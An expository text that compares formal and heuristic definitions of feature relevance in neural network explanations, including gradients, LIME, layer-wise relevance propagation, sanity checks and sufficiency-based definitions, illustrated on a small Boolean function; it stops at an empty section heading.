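# Formal definitions and heuristic justification of relevance in neural network explanations

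## What does it mean to say that an input feature is relevant?

A neural network classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers called features, which might be the pixel values of a photograph or a patient's age and earlier illnesses. Its output is a number called the classifier score, which measures how strongly the input belongs to some class, such as "boat" or "will die in intensive care". With d features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the network is a function f from [0,1]^d to [0,1], and f(x) is the score of the input x. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters on examples with known answers until the scores are right often enough.

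We can inspect the resulting function, but it is far too big to read. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) count about 50 million learned parameters in ResNet, a popular image classifier, and about 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. A printout of all of them would be a complete explanation, but hardly anyone could use it.

So researchers look for something shorter. Some want to know what the whole model has learned and which features it depends on in general. Others want to know why a particular input led to a particular output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the intensive-care network. A global method gives age one importance score for all patients, while a local method gives age a new score for each patient. The argument over relevance is mostly about the local case.

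A local method usually produces a relevance map, which gives each feature a score that is supposed to show how much it mattered to the decision. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) writes the score of feature x_i as R_i and, for images, colours each pixel by its score. In its example, a network has classified a photograph as "boat", and the high-scoring pixels appear in red. Relevance maps are also called feature attributions, heatmaps or saliency maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into per-feature contributions, and distinguishes this from explanations by rule, by example or by counterfactual (what would have had to differ for the output to change).

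A relevance map may give a pixel a score of 0.8, but it is hard to say what that score means. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that, for many popular methods, it is often unclear what a large or negative score implies about importance. Part of the difficulty is that "relevant" has several meanings in ordinary speech.

### Three readings of "relevant", on one small function

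A function with three features is enough to show this. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use the following one as an illustration:

f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3)

Each feature is 0 or 1, and so is the output. They draw it both as a logic circuit and as a small neural network, to show that networks generalise circuits. One way to write it as a network is f = 1 − r(x3 − r(x1 + x2 − 1)), where r(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit that many real networks apply at every neuron.

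There are two routes to an output of 1: either x1 and x2 are both 1, or x3 is 0. Take the input (1,1,1). The route through x1 and x2 is open, the route through x3 is closed, and f = 1. Here is what happens when one feature at a time flips:

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | x1 AND x2 | NOT x3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), the original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1,1), x1 flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1), x2 flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
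| (1,1,0), x3 flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under one everyday reading, the change reading, a feature is relevant if changing it changes the output. At the input (1,1,1), this makes x1 and x2 relevant and x3 irrelevant.

On another reading, the keep reading, a set of features is relevant if holding those features fixed preserves the output, whatever values the other features take. If x1 and x2 both stay at 1, then f stays at 1 regardless of x3. Keeping x1 alone is not enough, because f drops to 0 if x2 becomes 0 while x3 is 1. The keep reading therefore applies naturally to sets of features, while the change reading, at least in this simple form, considers them one by one.

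The two readings have picked out the same pair so far only because of the input chosen. At (1,1,0), both routes to 1 are open, so flipping any single feature leaves f at 1. On the change reading, no feature is then relevant, which is odd for a function that plainly depends on its inputs. On the keep reading, x3 alone is enough to keep the output at 1, and so is the pair x1 and x2. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* describes this pattern in general terms. A set of features can suffice to preserve the prediction and yet be dispensable, because the features outside the set preserve it just as well.

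The remaining everyday reading treats the network's score f(x) as a total to divide among the input features, so a feature is relevant to the extent that it contributes a share. Many relevance maps aim at something like this, and some methods require the relevance scores R_i to add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues contrast this reading with the change reading, using the example of a network that detects cars. Measuring how the score changes with small changes in the input shows "what makes this image more/less a car", rather than what makes it a car in the first place.

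Sensitivity and contribution can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose a model computes 3x1 + x2 and the input is x1 = 0, x2 = 2. The output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, but x1 contributes 3 × 0 = 0 to the output and x2 contributes all of it.

For the Boolean function, the share reading, unlike the others, might give x3 a negative score, meaning that x3 counted against the decision. This is because at (1,1,1), the value x3 = 1 closes one of the two routes to the output. Whether x3 should get a negative score, and how large, depends on the rule for dividing credit. One well-known rule, the Shapley value, averages a feature's marginal contribution over all the orders in which features can be added.

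There is more room for disagreement about relevance when a network has more than two possible answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" are different questions about the same photograph. Fur texture may be what separates the two breeds but have no bearing on why the network answered "dog" instead of "cat". Viewers who aren't told which question a saliency map addresses have to guess.

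"Relevance" has a wider range of meanings elsewhere in the field. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists several senses in which a feature might matter: it might have a statistical association with the real outcome, add information beyond the other features, improve predictions, change the output of the fitted function, or have a causal effect. The three readings above all concern the fitted function, which here is the network. A patient's age could affect the network's output but not the patient's survival, or vice versa. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025), which belongs to a tradition rooted in propositional logic, treats "relevant" and "necessary" as separate technical categories and adds "useful" for features that matter to the model in general.

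### Definition, algorithm and test

When a researcher presents a new relevance map, three things are usually in play, and it is easy to run them together.

A definition of relevance specifies which scores are correct, regardless of how they are computed. An algorithm produces scores, and a test evaluates them. In route planning, for example, "the route with the least total distance" is a definition, the navigation system's code is an algorithm, and timing some drivers is a test. The code might fail to find the shortest route. Or it might find the shortest route but do badly in the test, because the test measures time and the definition is about distance. These failures need different fixes, and we can only tell them apart if the definition is stated explicitly.

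Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat the definition of relevance, the algorithm and the test separately. They define a set of features as relevant if the expected classifier score stays nearly constant when those features are kept fixed and the others are randomised. Their algorithm is a heuristic that looks for good solutions to a relaxed version of the problem of finding such a set, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The test starts from a random input, restores the original features in order of their relevance scores, and tracks how quickly the classifier score recovers.

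Much well-known work does not define relevance separately from the algorithm that computes it. LIME, a popular method from 2016, perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model that approximates the network near that input. The linear model's weights serve as the relevance scores. Haufe and colleagues object that LIME's inventors never stated which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm also serves as the definition of importance.

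Without a definition of relevance, LIME's highlights can't be wrong, short of a programming bug. The user also has to choose how large a neighbourhood to sample, and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, their paper arguing that the field should put foundations before new methods, that nobody has made explicit what aspect of the explanation this choice should control. If two neighbourhoods yield different maps, we can't say without a definition whether one is a worse approximation to the right answer or both correctly answer different questions.

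Conflating the test with the definition also causes confusion, because any test assumes some reading of "relevant". For the Boolean function at (1,1,0), a test that alters one feature at a time would find no change in the output, so it would penalize a map that gives x3 a high score. On the keep reading, that score is correct, because fixing x3 keeps the output the same. The map fails because the test assumes a different reading.

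Raskutti and colleagues say that differences among definitions of relevance often matter more than differences among the algorithms that estimate it. Their own framework defines relevance only in part, by specifying when it should be zero. The (1,1,0) case suggests that even this condition is disputable, because x3 has zero relevance on the change reading but cannot have zero relevance on the keep reading.

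### The complaint of 2019, and the case for intuition

Macdonald and colleagues built most of their argument on the complaint that there was no formal definition of what it means for an input feature to be relevant to a classification decision. Researchers, they wrote, had so far judged the soundness of explanation methods mostly by comparing the results with human intuition about which features are important. They named two notable exceptions: Shapley values, which are justified by game theory, and pixel-flipping, which compares methods numerically by altering the pixels that a relevance map ranks highest.

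The complaint that the field had no formal definition of relevance was too strong if taken literally. Shih, Choi and Darwiche had given one in 2018 with prime implicant explanations, which are minimal sets of features that make all the other features irrelevant to the prediction. But their definition was for Bayesian network classifiers, and people who made heatmaps for neural networks had not adopted it. It would be fairer to say that the field had no agreed definition.

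Moshkovitz and colleagues find that feature-based explanations still have no gold-standard definition. They also used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning agreement between the explanation and the model's behaviour. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Fewer than a fifth of the papers dealt with feature attribution, so the 11% is not a count of definitions of relevance. Still, misreading by the language model is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Formal definitions have not kept pace with numerical testing, which has become common since 2019.

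Researchers and practitioners also still use intuition to judge explanations. In a survey of 34 of them in the same paper, 44.1% said they compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 35.3% said they used quantitative metrics.

Maybe relevance doesn't need a formal definition. People recognise many things they can't define, and if explanations exist for people's benefit, then people seem like reasonable judges of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, want more rigour but see some merit in this view. They observe that much evaluation in the field comes down to "you'll know it when you see it", and they count it in favour of the usual notions that they look right to people, who are the correct test subjects. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) adds that people often accept explanations from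 one another without any guarantee that they are correct.

Even Haufe and colleagues, who favour formal definitions, concede that nobody can readily validate a formalisation by formal means. Somebody has to judge whether the proposed definition captures what people wanted to know. So even those who insist on definitions need intuition to assess them. The remaining dispute is whether people should also use intuition to judge individual maps.

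Judging a heatmap by eye has a serious weakness. A person looking at the heatmap of the boat knows where the boat is, but not what the network used to recognise it. If the network had learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap would highlight the water and look wrong. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model uses a pattern nobody has noticed yet, and may also approve a wrong one. Gilpin and colleagues pass on a related warning that human graders tend to prefer simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on their approval can end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

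*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that understanding a model intuitively requires visualising it, and that visualising it already involves interpretation. When the input is a photograph, a viewer can check a relevance map against familiar shapes, but a row of a patient's measurements gives the viewer much less to check it against.

Intuitions about relevance differ even for the Boolean function, which is fully known and fits on one line. Two sensible people can disagree about whether x3 was relevant at (1,1,1). One says it wasn't, because flipping it changes nothing. The other says it was, because x3 = 1 counted against the output and is the only reason x1 and x2 mattered. If x3 had been 0, the output would have been 1 regardless of x1 and x2. Both people are right about f, so examining it again won't settle their disagreement.

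## How have heuristic relevance methods been justified?

Researchers who introduced methods without separately defining relevance defended them by arguing that the rule for computing the scores was plausible, that the resulting maps looked right, or that a map had exposed a real fault in a model. These arguments are stronger for some methods than for others, depending on how the methods work.

### Gradient sensitivity

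The simplest method scores a feature by how steeply the classifier score changes when that feature changes slightly. Montavon and colleagues write this as

R_i(x) = (∂f/∂x_i)²

which is the squared slope of f in the direction of feature i. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, delivers these slopes too, so the map is cheap. A common variant called gradient × input uses R_i(x) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. The reasoning behind it is common sense: a feature is relevant if it is present in the input and the network reacts to it. There is also a mathematical point in its favour. If a network consists of rectified linear units and has no bias terms (constants added inside a neuron), the products add up to exactly f(x), so they look like shares of the score.

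The plain gradient therefore does have a definition, namely the change reading of relevance applied to infinitely small changes. But such changes can be uninformative. In the network form of the Boolean function, f = 1 − r(x3 − r(x1 + x2 − 1)), every slope is zero at (1,1,0), so no feature gets any relevance. The input (1,1,1) lies on a kink, where f equals x1 + x2 − x3 on one side and stays constant at 1 on the other. A programmer has to pick a side, and gradient × input is (1, 1, −1) for the first and (0, 0, 0) for the second.

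Inputs rarely fall exactly on a kink, but deep networks have so many kinks that the slopes can jump between two nearly identical photographs. Montavon and colleagues show this with the function max(x1, x2), where both gradient maps change abruptly at x1 = x2 although the function itself does not. They think nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations, which is one of their arguments for a more elaborate method, layer-wise relevance propagation.

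### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted explanations that a layperson could read and that would work for any classifier, including ones with no usable gradient. For a photograph, LIME perturbs the input and fits its linear model in four steps:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels, and describe any version of it by a list z' of ones (patch present) and zeros (patch greyed out).
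2. Grey out random patches to produce many variants z, and run the classifier on each.
3. Give each variant a weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K patches.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z'))², plus a penalty that enforces the limit of K. Ribeiro and colleagues want the simple model to behave like the classifier near the input being explained, a property they call local fidelity.

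They also checked LIME against known answers. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to judge book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten features per review so that they could see which features it used. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of these features. This is better support than a picture that looks right, although recall doesn't penalise superfluous features. The check also works only on models simple enough to understand without LIME.

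### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the network's internal structure. It starts with the classifier score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input features. Under the basic rule, neuron k in the higher layer passes its relevance R_k to the neurons below in proportion to what each contributed to its input:

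R_{j←k} = (a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik) · R_k

Here a_j is the activation (the output) of lower neuron j, and w_jk is the weight on its connection to k. The relevance of neuron j is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above. Each neuron passes down exactly as much relevance as it has, so every layer has the same total and the feature scores add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation property to electric current, which splits at each junction of a circuit without loss.

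Conservation doesn't determine how relevance is divided among a neuron's inputs. Suppose that a neuron receives activations 2 and 1 through weights 1 and −1. Its output is 2 − 1 = 1, and let its relevance be 1 as well. The basic rule gives the two inputs relevances of 2 and −1. Another popular rule uses only positive contributions and gives them 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, so both rules satisfy conservation.

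It allows far more than these two. The positive-only rule belongs to a family of rules that distribute α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. For this neuron, 5 and −4 would be as acceptable as 2 and −1. The rules disagree about whether the input that pulled the output down counted against the decision or did not matter.

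Montavon and colleagues choose between rules mostly by past success. The setting α = 2, β = 1 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They advise readers to apply LRP to the kinds of network where it has worked before, and to keep the number of fully connected layers low because LRP tends to spread relevance too thinly there. If the heatmaps are still unsatisfactory, they suggest trying more rules and selecting one by pixel-flipping.

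This is sensible engineering advice, but it assumes that a diffuse heatmap is a bad one. A network might use evidence from across the image. Without an independent standard for correct scores, nobody can tell whether changing the rule has made the heatmap more accurate or only less diffuse.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to supply that independent account by deriving LRP's rules from a theorem of calculus. Near a point x̃, a smooth function is approximately its value at x̃ plus its slopes times the distance moved. If f(x̃) = 0, the whole of f(x) comes from the distance moved, and each feature's share is

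R_i = (slope of f at x̃ in direction i) · (x_i − x̃_i)

The point x̃ is called a root point. Applying the theorem to a whole network at once is difficult because the gradients are noisy, as described above, and a suitable root point is hard to find. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply it to one layer at a time. They assume that each neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive, roughly constant factor. This lets them treat the relevance as the output of a small neuron and decompose it again one layer further down.

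The neuron with activations 2 and 1 shows what the derivation achieves. Its output before rectification is x1 − x2, which is zero wherever x1 = x2. So every point (c, c) is a candidate root, and the formula gives the two inputs 2 − c and c − 1:

| Root point | Scores of the two inputs | Corresponding LRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 and −1 | basic rule |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | positive-only rule |
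| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | squared-weight rule, which divides relevance in proportion to w² |

Each rule now has a derivation, but we have to choose a root instead of a rule. Montavon and colleagues restrict the choice to roots that the layer could receive as input. For the hidden layers, this means activations of zero or more, so all three roots in the table qualify. Also requiring positive scores rules out (0, 0) but still allows every value of c from 1 to 2.

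Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the problem gets worse with depth. Decomposing relevance at a lower layer requires differentiating the relevance function from the layer above, which contains the root point. If the roots stay constant for small changes in the input, their derivatives are zero, and the procedure reduces to ∇f(x) times (x − x̃), feature by feature, plus the relevance at the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input, the method that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.

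If the roots shift with the layer's input, the product rule adds a term for how fast they shift. The theory places no limit on this rate, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any scores. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

The theory doesn't single out the map from LRP's positive-only rule as the right one. LRP maps still aren't arbitrary in practice, because anyone who always uses that rule will get the same map for the same network and input.

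The theorem also requires a root to lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning that no kink separates them. Sixt and Landgraf tested four rules on a three-layer network with random weights and found that every rule had some roots outside that region. For one rule, only 38.7% of the roots even had the same gradient as the input. A tiny untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

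In an earlier exchange over LRP, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argued in 2020 that positive-only maps barely depend on a network's later layers. Passing relevance back through a layer multiplies it by a matrix, and under this rule the matrices have no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices soon fixes the map's pattern, so only its overall brightness can vary. Arras, Osman and Samek (Samek is one of LRP's inventors) replied in 2022 by testing a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes. The positive-only maps highlighted the objects the questions were about, and the researchers suggested that the problem might become serious only in very deep networks.

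Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 maps. The maps changed when the question changed, but looked the same when the question was kept and a wrong answer was explained instead of the right one. They trace this difference to the network's design, which attaches the encoded question to every pair of image locations. A map could therefore pick out the right object without showing why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere".

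Other researchers have reduced the problem by using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional ones. Maps made this way differ between classes, but Sixt and Landgraf object that the maps are still insensitive to the later convolutional layers, apart from a coarse rescaling.

### Maps that look right

The question-answering network shows why a map shouldn't be trusted just because it highlights the right object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already studied this problem more systematically in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a separate experiment, they shuffled the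 training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks got over 95% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both experiments, and so did GradCAM, which makes coarser maps from the last convolutional layer. This was not true of guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. Its maps stayed practically the same no matter how many of the network's weights Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no neural network. People had found them convincing because they expect the important pixels to be at the edges of objects.

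For gradient × input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of the pixels stayed similar if the signs of their scores were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer would therefore have seen the same bird in two maps with different pixels counting for and against the decision.

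Failing the randomisation check is strong evidence against using a method to debug a network, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour, because a map of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, would also pass. Similarity between the maps of trained and randomised networks is not always a fault either. For example, a black pixel with the value 0 gets zero gradient × input in every network, trained or not, and on the share reading that is arguably correct. Haufe and colleagues count the check among the numerical tests that they think cannot establish correctness. It is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

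### The watermark

The best-known practical argument for LRP comes from a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that its LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared more often in one class than in the other, so the network could use it as a shortcut. Anyone who judged the map by whether it highlighted the horse would have rejected it, so LRP seems to have been more accurate than intuition here.

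However, the case has no control to show whether LRP would also have highlighted the watermark in a network that had not learned to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), whose group includes Haufe, tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. They trained one set of networks on data in which 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark, another set on data in which half of the pictures in each class had one, and a final set on data with no watermarks.

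The first set learned the shortcut. Its AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on data with the same bias and 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The maps hardly reflected this. In all three sets, and for all five methods tested (two of them LRP variants), pixels in the watermark's area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the network had trained on biased or balanced watermarks explained 2% to 3%.

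So a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network has learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues go further and conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture, largely regardless of the model. Their own figures leave room for doubt, because the AUROC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark. The watermark evidently affected these networks' scores, so a map that highlights it is not mistaken on the change reading.

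They also reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and retrained the networks, which performed as well as before. Under the ε variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. This variant coincides with gradient × input in bias-free networks of rectified linear units, so a pixel's score depends on the number used to encode its colour. This result is harder to excuse, because the way an image is stored should not affect which parts of it count as relevant.

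The 2019 discovery still stands because Lapuschkin and colleagues followed up on the map and established that the watermark was tied to the class. The map gave them a good lead but could not have confirmed it by itself.

One experiment tested LIME's practical usefulness with a proper comparison. Ribeiro and colleagues used two text classifiers that distinguished writing about atheism from writing about Christianity. One had learned to use accidental clues, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, while the other was trained on data from which researchers had removed many of these clues. The flawed classifier was more accurate on the ordinary test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers who saw LIME's explanations of both classifiers were good at picking the better one. A simpler method that deletes words until the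 prediction changes also helped them, so the benefit was not unique to LIME.

The more famous experiment in the LIME paper used a classifier deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and afterwards only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. But the students saw only this classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME would also have highlighted snow for a classifier that ignored it.

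### Does the method define the problem it solves?

Haufe and colleagues attribute such difficulties to circularity. They argue that if an algorithm is not based on a formal problem or cost function, as with LIME, "the method defines the problem it solves".

The criticism is too strong for LIME, which has a cost function. The usual algorithm only approximates the minimum, selecting K features with one kind of regression and then fitting their weights with another, so its answer can be wrong by LIME's own standard even if the code has no bugs. For the review classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues could also check the explanations against the features that those models were known to use.

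Yet the cost function is not specific enough to define relevance, because the weights that minimise it depend on the neighbourhood width σ, which the user sets. For example, take the Boolean function at (1,1,1), where 0 means a feature is absent, and fit a linear model with a constant term. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that only the input and its three one-flip neighbours count, the best weights are 1, 1 and 0. If all eight combinations count equally, the best weights are 1/4, 1/4 and −3/4. Widening the neighbourhood therefore changes x3 from an irrelevant feature to the most important one. Each set of weights minimises the cost exactly for its neighbourhood, so neither is a bad approximation. By setting σ, the user has chosen what the weights measure, probably without knowing it.

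This criticism does not apply to the plain gradient, which has a meaning independent of backpropagation and can be checked by slightly changing the input. People may argue that the gradient is the wrong thing to measure, but that is a separate objection. The criticism applies most to LRP, whose rules do not minimise any stated objective. Conservation permits endless alternatives to those rules, and the theory meant to select among them fails to do so.

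Developers of LRP-type methods have become more explicit about what these methods do not guarantee. In *MambaLIFT*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Kakati and Puhan (2026) adapt relevance propagation to VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture in several directions while updating an internal memory. They divide up the difference between the scores of the input and a reference image, and confirm that their relevance scores add up to this difference as exactly as computer arithmetic allows. But they call this "an accounting property" and note that it does not guarantee that an explanation is unique or faithful.

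Kakati and Puhan also give a theoretical justification. Where the network multiplies two changing quantities, they split the joint effect equally, which agrees with the Shapley value for that one multiplication, though not for the network as a whole. Their evidence for faithfulness is empirical and comes from pixel-flipping, the test that Montavon and colleagues had recommended for selecting rules. If researchers select a rule with a test and then cite the same test in its support, that support is partly a result of the selection. Kakati and Puhan partly guard against this by tuning on one set of images and testing on another. Their method beat an earlier LRP adaptation when they replaced the removed pixels with the mean colour, but not when they used a blurred version of the image.

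## Can relevance be defined as what suffices to preserve the prediction?

Unlike the developers of LIME and LRP, Macdonald and colleagues started from a definition, which turns the keep reading of relevance into something measurable.

Take an input x and any set S of its features. Keep the values in S, and replace every other feature with a random value from a probability distribution V, the reference distribution. This gives a partly scrambled input y, which they call an obfuscation of x. The distortion of S is

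D(S) = E[½ · (f(x) − f(y))²]

where E stands for the average over the random replacements. If D(S) is close to zero, the network gives nearly the same score however the other features turn out. Keeping every feature achieves this trivially, so the interesting sets are small. For a tolerance ε, Macdonald and colleagues define

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

where |S| is the number of features in S. The features in the smallest set within the tolerance are the relevant ones.

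The terms "rate" and "distortion" come from the theory of lossy compression, in which a computer reconstructs something close to the original picture from a short description. The rate is the length of the description, the distortion is the error of the reconstruction, and engineers trade one against the other. Here S is the short description, and random values fill in whatever it omits. The distortion is the change in the classifier score, so a reconstruction that looks nothing like a boat still counts as perfect if the network gives it the same score for "boat" as the original.

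Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, reverse the problem by fixing the number of features and looking for the set with the least distortion. Both versions produce a set of features and do not divide the score among them. Kolek and colleagues consider this an advantage for images, where a single pixel means little by itself.

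### Relevant sets of the Boolean function

For functions whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1, Wäldchen and colleagues state the idea as a probability. The set S is δ-relevant for f and x if

P(f(y) = f(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ

where a fair coin decides every feature outside S. This is the same definition in another form. A changed output contributes ½ to the distortion and an unchanged one contributes nothing, so S is δ-relevant exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2.

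Take f = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) at the input (1,1,1), where f = 1. If we keep x1, the coin for x3 comes up 0 half the time, which makes f = 1. In the other half, f = 1 only if x2 comes up 1. The total is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The other sets work out in the same way:

| Features kept | Probability that f stays 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 3/16 |
| x1 alone, or x2 alone | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| x3 alone | 1/4 | 3/8 |
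| x3 together with x1, or with x2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

Which features are relevant depends on δ. At δ = 0.7 one feature is enough, and above 3/4 it takes both x1 and x2. At δ = 0.6 the smallest set is empty, because setting every feature by coin toss produces a 1 five times out of eight. This is partly reasonable, since an output that nearly every input produces hardly needs a special reason. But if a network answers "no tumour" for 99% of randomised scans, then at δ = 0.95 no feature of any scan is relevant to that answer, and a doctor who wanted to know which features the network had used would learn nothing.

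The answer also need not be unique. At δ = 0.7, x1 and x2 tie and the definition gives no reason to prefer either, so two maps that highlight entirely different features can both be correct.

The row for x3 shows that revealing more of the input can make the output less likely. Keeping x3 alone lowers the probability from 5/8 to 1/4, and adding it to x1 lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because x3 = 1 is evidence against an output of 1. No smallest set includes x3, whatever the value of δ, so x3 is irrelevant at (1,1,1) under this definition, as one person said. Yet keeping x3 alone moves the probability three times as far from 5/8 as keeping x1 or x2 alone does. The definition selects features that suffice for a decision, so it leaves out a feature that counts against the decision, even one with a large effect.

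### Probable and guaranteed sufficiency

Setting δ = 1 removes the threshold. When there are finitely many inputs and all are equally likely, an output preserved with probability 1 is preserved under every possible replacement. Researchers who study explanation with formal logic were already using this stricter condition. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) calls a set of features an abductive explanation if fixing them guarantees the prediction and removing any of them from the set would lose that guarantee. For Boolean classifiers, this is the prime implicant explanation of Shih, Choi and Darwiche.

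At (1,1,1), the only abductive explanation is {x1, x2}. At (1,1,0) there are two, {x3} and {x1, x2}. The second is larger but still qualifies, because dropping either of its features would leave the prediction no longer guaranteed. The rate-distortion definition minimizes the number of features, so at zero tolerance it would select only {x3}.

Marques-Silva pairs abductive explanations with contrastive ones. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they vary and the rest stay fixed. At (1,1,0) these are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, since the output drops to 0 only if x3 flips together with x1 or x2. He reports a theorem that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Here x3 belongs to both contrastive explanations, while x1 and x2 belong to one each, so the abductive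 explanations are {x3} and {x1, x2}.

It follows that a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. This partly resolves the earlier conflict between the "keep" and "change" readings. If several features may change together, both readings include all three features at (1,1,0) and exclude x3 at (1,1,1). They still group the features differently, because the "keep" reading explains why the model made its prediction and the "change" reading explains why it didn't make a different one.

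Fixing more features can never destroy a guarantee, so to check that no feature is superfluous, it is enough to try removing each one separately. This check can fail for probabilities, because fixing more features can lower them. Suppose that δ = 0.7 at (1,1,1) and we go through the features once, dropping each one if the remaining set is still relevant. Without x1, the probability is 1/2, so x1 stays. The same happens with x2. We can then drop x3, which leaves {x1, x2}, even though x1 or x2 alone would have been enough.

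A guarantee covers every input that shares the fixed values, so it is useful for finding faults. Marques-Silva describes a published decision tree for diagnosing a form of meningitis. An abductive explanation showed that the tree gives this diagnosis to any patient over five who lives in a rural area, regardless of the tested symptoms. This is proved for the tree, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks plausible.

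Abductive explanations guarantee the prediction, but they can be too long for people to take in. Marques-Silva presents probabilistic explanations as a remedy, since these need only preserve the prediction with probability at least δ. In another of his examples, a decision tree classifies tic-tac-toe boards by whether there is an X in each of five squares. One board has an X in the top-right and bottom-right squares and in none of the other three, and these two X's guarantee its classification. Keeping only the top-right X preserves the classification for 14 of the 16 ways to fill in the other four squares, a probability of 0.875. That one square is therefore enough when δ = 0.85.

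For photographs, a set S that satisfies the guarantee might have to contain most of the picture. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a small perturbation of the input can radically change a network's decision. The guarantee fails if any such perturbation is confined to the pixels outside S, however unlikely random values are to produce it.

Probable sufficiency is therefore the more practical definition for images, but it no longer rules out one of the problems Marques-Silva finds with informal explanations, which is that the same explanation can fit both an approved and a rejected loan application. An explanation that preserves the decision with probability 0.875 also has this problem, although its rate of exceptions is known. That rate depends on how likely each replacement is.

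### What should replace the missing features?

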